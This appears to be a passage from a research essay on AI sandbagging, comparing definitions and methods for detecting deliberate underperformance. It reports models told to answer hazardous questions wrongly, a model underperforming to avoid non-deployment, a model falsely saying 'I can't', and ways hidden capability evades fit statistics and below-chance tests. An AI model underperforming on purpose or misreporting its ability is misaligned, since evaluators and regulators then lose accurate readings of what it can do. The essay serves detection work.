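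Suppose a model's training text happens to include weaker models' answers to a standard test, and the model picks up their mistakes and scores below its ability. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* does not count this as sandbagging because nobody intended it. A reader who commented on the paper doubted that this was a useful place to draw the line, since much the same thing might be happening inside the model as when a developer lowers its score deliberately. That is a good point for an engineer who wants to fix the model. A regulator would still care about intent because legal responsibility often depends on it, though it may be hard to prove what a developer or a model believed.

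The definitions also differ on where sandbagging can happen. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes underperformance during "alignment phases", when developers train a model to behave as they want, and LessWrong's *Sandbagging (AI)* includes training in general. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, doesn't limit sandbagging to tests or training. It tells Claude not to give a deliberately worse answer while "implying that this is the best it can do". Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, as long as it makes clear that it isn't fully helping.

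By that standard, the hidden limit on Claude Fable 5 that Goldman reported would be sandbagging if a company's choice counts as well as the model's. It wouldn't fit the narrower definition, because Anthropic aimed the limit at customers' requests, not at a test.

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* describes a harmless example of what it calls "sandbagging-like" behaviour. When researchers asked an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, whether it could draw a cat out of text characters, it said yes and drew one. When they asked about a bomb, it said that it had no ability to draw. About three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects they tried produced this switch, and none produced the reverse. Nobody had told the model to deny anything. An honest refusal would have been "I won't", but the model said "I can't". Anthropic made no strong claim about the cause.

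An older use of "sandbagging", by Ethan Perez and colleagues in 2022, describes models that give less accurate answers to people who seem less able to check them, such as novices. Such a model might explain springs correctly to a physics professor but badly to a first-year student. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* treats this as an edge case, because it isn't clear that anyone expects to benefit.

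For a novice target, the most important disagreement is whether a developer can sandbag. Shanghai AI Lab and LessWrong describe sandbagging only as something a model does. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* also includes "developer sandbagging" and describes an imaginary company whose model is very good at changing people's political opinions. Under pressure to release it, the company makes the model do badly on a regulator's persuasion test. The regulator gets a wrong result even though the model has no plan of its own.

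### Four questions that separate the cases

Four questions distinguish sandbagging from other reasons a model might perform badly: whether the ability is absent or suppressed, who chose the level of performance, who knows about it, and whether the model performs the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

| Case | Absent or held back? | Who chose the level? | Who knows? | Same in tests and in use? |
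|---|---|---|---|---|
| True inability | Absent | Often nobody, though a developer may have left the subject out of training | Perhaps nobody, until someone tests the model | Yes |
| Refusal | Usually held back | Usually the developer | Everyone who sees the refusal | Usually, if the safeguards are the same |
| Disclosed novice limit | Either, depending on the method | The developer | The developer, evaluators and users | Yes, unless the developer lifts it for a test |
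| Silent degradation | Held back | The developer | Only the developer | Yes, if the same requests trigger it in both |
| Sandbagging | Held back | The model or the developer | Only whoever chose it | Usually not, because the model does worse in tests |

A developer could move a model from one row to another without changing any of its answers. If the developer stopped telling people about a novice limit that held knowledge back, the limit would become silent degradation. Keeping the limit secret to pass an evaluation would be developer sandbagging under the definition in *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*.

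A developer can disclose that a limit exists and still leave evaluators unsure how much it affected a result. Fable 5, for example, openly falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 when a question is blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the testing company Vals AI for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. Neither figure measures how well Fable 5 itself would have done on all the questions. In some tests, evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

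### A model trained to answer like a novice

Suppose a developer trains a model with a chess master's skill to play like a beginner. The model keeps its knowledge but plays weak moves against everyone. The developer calls this a safeguard, and it works as one with ordinary opponents.

An evaluator who doesn't know about the training would conclude that the model can't play chess well. That conclusion would fit the games most people get but underestimate what the model can do, which matters because the safeguard could fail.

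Unlike the Volkswagen cars, this model behaves the same way in tests and in use, so comparing its test results with its everyday games would show no difference. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* would still count it as underperforming, because the paper compares a model's performance with the best anyone can get from it, and this model still has a master's skill.

Whether the underperformance is also strategic depends on the developer. Imagine two companies that limit identical chess models to novice play. The first publishes a description of the limit and gives evaluators a version without it. The second says nothing, because a low score lets it release the model without expensive precautions. Only the second is clearly sandbagging. But motives are often mixed, and the first company might also welcome a low score.

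Whether the developer tells evaluators about the limit is therefore a better practical guide than its motive, and easier to check. Evaluators who know about the limit can measure the model's full skill and then judge separately how well the limit works. Anthropic did something similar when it reported how skilled Claude Opus 5 was at computer attacks with the usual safeguards turned off.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The methods must also match the abilities of potential misusers and the way the developer expects the model to be used. If the developer of the chess model knew about the master's skill and tested only the beginner, it would find it hard to say that it had minimised under-elicitation,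 though it could argue that expected use means games against the beginner.

If the developer had kept chess out of the training data instead, an evaluator who didn't know this would still reach the right conclusion, because the model would have no hidden skill. Unlearning is harder to classify, because a developer may sincerely report that it has removed knowledge when it has only suppressed the model's answers. That would mislead the evaluator in much the same way, even though nobody meant to deceive them.

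The model's own statements can also mislead people. A convincing imitation of a beginner would present each weak move as its best effort, which Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to do. A model that said "I only play at beginner level here" would be more honest, though less realistic as a novice.

### Telling models to underperform

In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (November 2026), Qi, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a direct instruction can lower a model's scores. They tested seven models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, on 50 hazardous and 50 harmless questions in each of biology, chemistry and computer security. The hazardous questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used to test their filtered models. Each model answered every question three times under each condition.

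In one condition, the researchers told the models to answer incorrectly whenever a correct answer could help someone cause harm. The ranges below show the lowest and highest figures among the seven models.

| | Hazardous questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the instruction | 79.1–89.1% | 84.4–87.8% |
| Fall in accuracy with the instruction | 19.6–39.3 points | 0.2–3.8 points |

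An instruction to get things wrong might simply confuse a model. To allow for this, Qi and colleagues subtracted the change on harmless questions from the change on hazardous ones. If H is accuracy on hazardous questions, B is accuracy on harmless ones, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for without and with the instruction, the difference is

D = (H₁ − H₀) − (B₁ − B₀).

For example, if a model fell from 85% to 55% on hazardous questions and from 86% to 84% on harmless ones, D would be −30 − (−2) = −28 points. The real values ranged from −17.3 to −36.2. The average was most negative in chemistry, at −43.9 points, compared with −22.4 in computer security and −18.0 in biology.

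These models had the ability, since they showed it when they didn't get the instruction. Judging from the ranges, every model given the instruction still answered between about 40% and 70% of the hazardous questions correctly, above the 25% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that the questions aren't dangerous themselves, so a model following the instruction carefully might decide that many of them were safe to answer.

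Qi and colleagues could rule out ignorance because they also had scores without the instruction. An evaluator who didn't know about the instruction might not think to look for such a comparison.

Telling the models that they were being evaluated, without asking them to underperform, had a much smaller effect. Six of the seven did worse on hazardous questions relative to harmless ones, by between 0.2 and 2.9 points. That fits a slight tendency to hold back during tests, but the differences are too small to support a strong conclusion.

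Qi and colleagues call the behaviour "selective underperformance" and count it as a violation even when the prompt asks for it. In their framework, the designer or deployer sets a model's obligations, and in this task the model was obliged to answer every question as well as possible. An instruction in the prompt doesn't change that obligation, partly because it might come from an attacker. A developer who openly required beginner-level answers would presumably be authorising the same low scores. Their definition therefore depends on both what the model does and who has the authority to set the level.

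### Is an obedient model sandbagging?

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute object to drawing conclusions about strategy from experiments like this. They compare research on "scheming" by AI models with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In the 1970s, several researchers believed that apes were learning to use signs as a language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show this with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he found from the recordings that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

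In a widely cited earlier experiment on sandbagging, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and the model did. Summerfield and colleagues raise a similar objection to this research, that the model may simply have been following instructions. They also distinguish capability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked. The experiment shows that the model can answer wrongly when told to, but it is very little evidence that the model would do so unasked.

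The objection applies equally to the November study, and Qi and colleagues concede that their result may reflect how models follow instructions that come with a justification. It is a good objection to the claim that these models were pursuing a plan of their own.

An evaluation can give a false result even if the model has no plan, just as regulators got false readings from Volkswagen's cars. In developer sandbagging, the strategy belongs to the company, and the model only has to obey. That explanation is therefore reassuring about the model's motives but not about the test result. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) are similarly careful in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They describe models that they trained to underperform as "a proxy for sandbagging", which lets them study whether evaluators can detect the problem without claiming that the models chose to underperform.

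This reply works well for a novice target, because a developer sets the level and wants the model to comply. It is weaker evidence that models sandbag for their own reasons. Showing that would require evidence from models that nobody told to perform badly.

One experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe comes closer to sandbagging. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics research and told it that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without this warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The researchers hadn't directly told it to give wrong answers, but they had supplied both the goal and the reason to hold back. Claude 3 Sonnet's claims that it couldn't draw avoid that problem, since nobody had given it a goal or a reason. But saying "I can't" when asked to draw a bomb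 is very different from planning to pass an evaluation.

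## How could anyone check that a model is at novice level?

Suppose a developer claims that its new model has only a beginner's ability in school mathematics. An evaluator gives the model a test, and it gets half the questions right, as a class of beginners did. An expert-level model with gaps in some topics could get the same score, and so could a capable model that withholds correct answers. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator needs to know which questions the model got wrong and why.

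### Which half did they get right?

Suppose two pupils, Anna and Ben, take a test of four questions. The difficulties below are invented and use the Rasch scale, and the chances are for a pupil with an ability of 0.

| Question | Difficulty | Chance of success | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 35 | −2 | 88% | Right | Wrong |
| 52 − 38 | −1 | 73% | Right | Wrong |
| Solve 5x − 4 = 2x + 8 | 1 | 27% | Wrong | Right |
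| Solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 | 2 | 12% | Wrong | Right |

Both pupils score 50%, and the Rasch model gives both an ability of 0. But Anna got the easy half right, while Ben solved a quadratic equation and couldn't add 27 and 35. A teacher would probably accept Anna's score and want an explanation for Ben's.

A common fit statistic, infit, measures how surprising a set of answers is. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of success from the Rasch formula, then

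infit = Σ(x − P)² / ΣP(1 − P).

The top of the fraction measures how far the answers were from the formula's predictions. The bottom is the average distance for someone who fits the formula, so the expected value is 1. Anna's infit is 0.17/0.60, or about 0.3, so her answers were more predictable than expected. Ben's is 2.62/0.60, or about 4.3, so his were much less predictable than expected.

Anna's result on the four questions is not suspicious, because a pupil with an ability of 0 would give exactly her pattern of answers 41% of the time. The same pupil would give Ben's pattern about once in a thousand tests.

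On longer tests, people's infit values usually stay fairly close to 1. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) reports infit values between 0.88 and 1.18 for the questions in a new university test. It also cites a complaint that researchers don't agree on which values are acceptable, so whether a value counts as normal depends partly on who is judging.

A result like Ben's would be a reason to doubt that a model is at novice level. A physicist with random gaps in her knowledge would probably have a high infit, even if her score matched a first-year student's.

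### Strange patterns without sandbagging

Some models produce patterns like Ben's without being asked to hold back. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 71 language models on medical exam questions sorted by difficulty. Most of the 15 weakest models did steadily worse as the questions got harder. A small model from Mistral, for example, fell from 73.1% on the easiest questions to 2.6% on the hardest.

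Four of the 15 models did not follow this pattern. One small programming model got 9.6% of the easy questions right but 13.7% of the medium ones. Codex-mini, near the top of the ranking, scored 88.5% on the easiest questions and 98.1% on slightly harder ones. Luo and colleagues suspect that these models were responding to the familiar format of a question, but they leave the cause open. An evaluator who treated every such result as sandbagging would wrongly flag some models that were performing as well as they could.

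The order of difficulty in this study also came from the models' own results. To check a claim that a model is at novice level, an evaluator would need to know which questions human beginners find hard, and these may be quite different from the ones models find hard. In Balog and Bakken's reading test, for instance, the simulated ten-year-olds struggled with different questions from the real pupils.

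### Holding back on some questions or on all of them

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured how often a fit statistic detects a deliberate change in a model's behaviour. They tested refusals rather than knowledge, using 196 harmful requests and counting each refusal as a right answer. To change the behaviour, they told models that an evaluation was under way and to be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every request, and others only for one category of harm or only when a particular phrase appeared.

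The researchers set the alarm to go off for 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of the runs in which models changed their behaviour for one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of those in which models were more cautious throughout. A model that changes its behaviour everywhere looks much like an ordinary model at a different level, just as a strong pupil who carefully copied Anna's answers would look like Anna.

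Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed an earlier estimate of the same model's level to catch most of these uniform changes. With that estimate, a 40-question test flagged 84% of them.

If a capable model were held uniformly at beginner's level across a whole subject, its answers might fit the Rasch model well, in which case the fit statistic wouldn't flag them. Evaluators could learn from an earlier record that the model used to do better, but the developer would already have announced that drop. They couldn't tell from the record whether the developer had removed the knowledge or the model was holding it back.

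The percentages may not apply to tests of knowledge, where a model has to choose a wrong answer instead of refusing. The researchers also warn that models trained to underperform might be harder to detect than models that are only prompted to do so.

### Answers that are too predictable

Low infit can also be informative, especially when a model imitates many people. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used a survey in which 6,245 Korean adults rated how well they could do 14 tasks on computers and mobile devices, such as sending a file. The researchers had the language model gpt-oss-120b answer the same questions in the roles of 1,300 invented people with a realistic mix of ages, education, regions and sexes.

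They then calculated infit for each question by adding up the surprises across people, using difficulties from the human answers. For the real adults, infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. For the model, it was between 0.45 and 0.68 on 12 of the 14 questions, so the model's answers were much more predictable than people's. On the other two questions, both about scanning for malware, infit was 1.46 and 1.78, because the model treated this task as far harder than people did.

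The model also almost never played someone with no skill. On the computer tasks, real adults chose the lowest rating 21.5% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model. Among people aged 60 or over with no more than primary education, 86% gave the lowest rating for every computer task, but none of the simulated people did. More background information didn't fully solve this. When the description said the person hadn't used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest rating for 17% of the computer tasks. Real people who reported the same chose it for 78%.

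Cronbach's alpha, a more familiar statistic that measures how consistently people answer related questions, would not have revealed the problem. It was about 0.94 for the model and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the adults.

This is fairly strong evidence that one model's imitation of a population differed from the real population. It is weaker evidence about claims that a model is at novice level, because the adults rated their own skills and nobody tested them. Song and Hong also describe low infit as a sign of a discrepancy, not as a detector of artificial answers. A model with a novice ceiling is one test-taker, so its answers need not show the variety of a whole population.

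Better instructions can also make an imitation much harder to spot. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the answers of 536 middle-school pupils to 15 questions on subtracting fractions. The researchers divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing and simplifying, which gives 32 possible combinations of skills. Because two pupils with the same score may lack different skills, they told the model exactly which skills each simulated pupil had.

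Without this information, the difficulty ranking of the questions for one Gemini model's simulated pupils had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ranking for real pupils. The correlation rose to 0.86 with a random mix of skill profiles and to 0.90 with a mix based on the real pupils. Such simulations could help people who write exams. But the model could subtract fractions throughout, so a convincing pattern of mistakes can't show that a model lacks the knowledge to avoid them.

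### Scoring worse than a guesser

Psychologists have a much older test for people who may be faking an inability, such as memory loss or deafness. They ask many questions with two possible answers and tell the person to guess when unsure. Someone who doesn't know the answers should get about half of them right, so a score well below half suggests that the person knows the right answers and is deliberately avoiding them.

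*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect picked the wrong set every time, more than ten times in a row. Someone guessing would have a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of being wrong ten times in a row.

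A longer test doesn't need such a perfect record of failure. Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, set out the calculation for hearing tests. If there are n questions and a guesser has a chance p of getting each one right, the probability of exactly k right answers is

P(k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Suppose someone gets 15 out of 50 two-choice questions right. A guesser would average 25. The formula gives a guesser a 0.20% chance of getting exactly 15 right and about a 0.3% chance, or 1 in 300, of getting 15 or fewer. A score of 15 is therefore better evidence of knowledge than a score of 25.

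A below-chance score has possible causes other than deliberate avoidance. Steffens and colleagues mention faulty equipment and systematic errors by the listener or the examiner. Real beginners can make systematic errors too. Suppose every question offered the right answer and the answer produced by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. A pupil who followed that rule could get almost all the borrowing questions wrong without knowing how to do any of them. So a below-chance score might come from an honest novice if the test's wrong answers match common misconceptions.

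The test also misses many people who are faking. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies the test catches 40% to 60% of fakers and correctly clears about 95% of honest people. Roughly 40% of fakers avoid the right answers, but 45% to 50% realise that this looks suspicious and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

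Orthey and colleagues looked for traces of this mixing in 73 students who pretended to be colour-blind. People who try to produce a random sequence usually switch between options too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. In a standard test, the number of switches between right and wrong answers distinguished the students from simulated guessers with an accuracy of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it gives some evidence of faking but is far from conclusive.

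They also describe earlier research that varied the difficulty of the questions. Honest people gradually did worse as the questions got harder. Fakers did worse than chance on the easy questions and closer to chance on the hard ones, presumably because they could no longer tell which answers to avoid.

A below-chance score could count against a claim that a model is ignorant, if misconceptions and faults in the test can't explain the score. A score at or above chance can't confirm the claim, because a capable model could get one by deliberately answering only some of the questions wrong.

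### Models that prefer the letter E

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tried this method on three small language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions each in physics, law, psychology and economics. Every question had ten options, so a guesser would score 10%. Cacioli told the models to underperform and act like a much weaker model.

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, largely did not follow the instruction. Llama-3-8B did, and its psychology score fell from 57.6% to 41.8%, but mainly because it chose options in the middle of the list. E and F made up 58% of its answers. In physics, when E was the correct answer, the model scored 33 percentage points higher than it had without the instruction.

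In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that each answer moved to a different letter, to test whether the questions just had tempting wrong answers at E and F. Llama-3-8B still chose E about half the time (51.2% before the rotation and 49.9% after). It got 72.1% of the questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

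The preference was strong but not a fixed rule. Cacioli planned to classify the model as answering by position if it chose the same letter before and after the rotation on more than half of the questions. The model did so on only 37.3%, partly because it often switched between E, F and G.

The first study also showed that two of the models could avoid right answers when the instruction was more specific. When Cacioli told them to pick the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4% in economics and Phi's to 3.0% in both economics and psychology. So these models could recognise the right answers, and the below-chance test failed because they didn't treat "underperform" as an instruction to find the right answer and choose another.

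Cacioli also asked the models to answer as a struggling undergraduate, which is closer to a novice target, but this had even less effect. Scores never fell by more than five points and rose slightly in four of the 12 combinations, so there was hardly any underperformance for a test to detect.

A sudden preference for one answer letter could be a clue that a model is holding back, and anyone can look for it without access to the model's internals. But only one model showed it clearly, and nobody knows how often other unusual prompts would produce the same effect in a model that wasn't holding back. Cacioli expects that more capable models might choose wrong answers by their content, without favoring one letter.

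The below-chance test would probably have missed larger models too. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the seven much stronger models apparently all stayed above chance when told to get hazardous questions wrong. Cacioli also points to auditing games run by Taylor and colleagues, in which models trained to underperform imitated weaker models well enough to defeat checks based on accuracy. A developer with a novice target would also be trying to match a weaker test-taker's scores, though openly.

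### A test for a model that wants to be released

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* describes an imaginary agent instead of testing a language model. The agent wants to behave dangerously and knows that evaluators are watching. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain rewards, like someone choosing between slot machines.

The agent does 50 tasks and chooses one of five actions each time. It earns between 0 and 90 points per task, with more points for more dangerous results. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise they release it, and it acts unsupervised for a further period with no limit on its total. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the agent does best by holding back during the evaluation.

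Their test calculates how likely the whole sequence of scores would be if the agent were incompetent, and divides this by how likely it would be if the agent were following the best sandbagging strategy. They define an incompetent agent as one that always chooses the weakest action.

| Score on one task | Chance with the strongest action | Chance with the weakest action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 95% |
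| 90 | 75% | 1% |

Suppose the agent scores 90 on its first task. If a sandbagger would begin with its strongest action, this score is 75 times as likely for the sandbagger as for the incompetent agent. If the sandbagger then switches to the weakest action and scores 0, that 0 is equally likely under both explanations, so it adds no evidence.

This is why the test works best when the evaluators are lenient. With a limit of 1,000 points, a sandbagger's best strategy begins with roughly five to ten strong answers, which reveal that it is sandbagging. In simulations, the test was almost perfect with a limit of 500 points. With a limit of 100, it was almost useless if the agent expected even 100 further tasks after its release. Always choosing the weakest action would average 120 points over 50 tasks, so a sandbagger has little room to do anything else, and its scores look like those of an agent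 that can't do any better.

The researchers suggest that sandbagging would be easier to detect if a model didn't know how strict the evaluation was or how much freedom it might have afterwards. They concede that an advanced model might anticipate their test and hold back in a less obvious way.

The method's assumptions are a poor fit for a claim that a model performs like a novice. Beginners don't take the weakest action every time, and they may do quite well on easy tasks. The method would allow a different description of incompetence, but someone would first have to work out how often a beginner gets each score. The method also assumes that the model is holding back for its own benefit and has calculated the best way to do so. If a developer had trained the model to perform at a beginner's level, the test would be checking for a strategy that the model doesn't have.

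### Looking inside the model

A model's answers can't show directly whether it has suppressed knowledge, so some researchers examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compared this activity for subjects that models knew and made-up subjects.

For example, the researchers might take a question about Harry Potter and write a second version that replaces his name with an unfamiliar one. Subtracting the model's activity on the second version from its activity on the first removes most of the effect of the wording and leaves the effect of the name. They did this for many questions about the same subject. They expected the differences to point in similar directions if the model knew the subject and to scatter if it didn't.

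One of their measures is the squared distance between two directions,

d² = 2 − 2 cos α,

where α is the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they are at right angles. The researchers tested ten models on 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about authors whom the creators of a benchmark had invented. On average, this measure was 1.2 higher for the invented authors, and it was higher in all ten models. They measured each model at the layer that gave the clearest separation, which would flatter the result, but a fixed layer about 80% of the way through worked about as well.

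The method also showed that the pattern inside a Llama model with eight billion parameters hardly changed after one kind of unlearning, although the model's answers no longer overlapped with the correct ones at all. This suggests that the unlearning mainly changed what the model said and left much of its knowledge in place, even though it would have looked like a complete success in a test of answers alone.

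However, Peleg and colleagues stress that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows, meaning no certain record to check a measurement against. The ideal comparison would be a model trained from scratch on text that provably never mentions the subject, but training one is usually too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come fairly close to this on a small scale, although no filter is perfect. Peleg and colleagues used invented authors because no model could have read about them before the benchmark existed.

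That makes the method better suited to checking whether a developer has removed a whole topic than to checking whether a model is at novice level. A first-year biology student has heard of viruses, so a model at her level should also show signs of knowing about them. The researchers compared only known and unknown subjects, most of them fictional, and list different levels of knowledge and technical subjects as future work. Nobody has shown that this kind of measurement can distinguish a beginner's understanding of viruses from a virologist's.

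### What a trial with beginners would measure

An evaluator could also run an uplift trial with human beginners, but that measures how much the model helps them rather than how much it knows.

In mathematics, a model at the level of an average beginner could still help below-average pupils or catch other pupils' careless mistakes. The trial could therefore make a novice-level model look more skilled than it is, just as users' own limits can hide a model's expertise.

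For a developer worried about misuse by beginners, how much the model helps them may matter more than the model's own level. But the trial's result applies only to people like its participants who use the model as they did, while a novice ceiling has to hold for every user.
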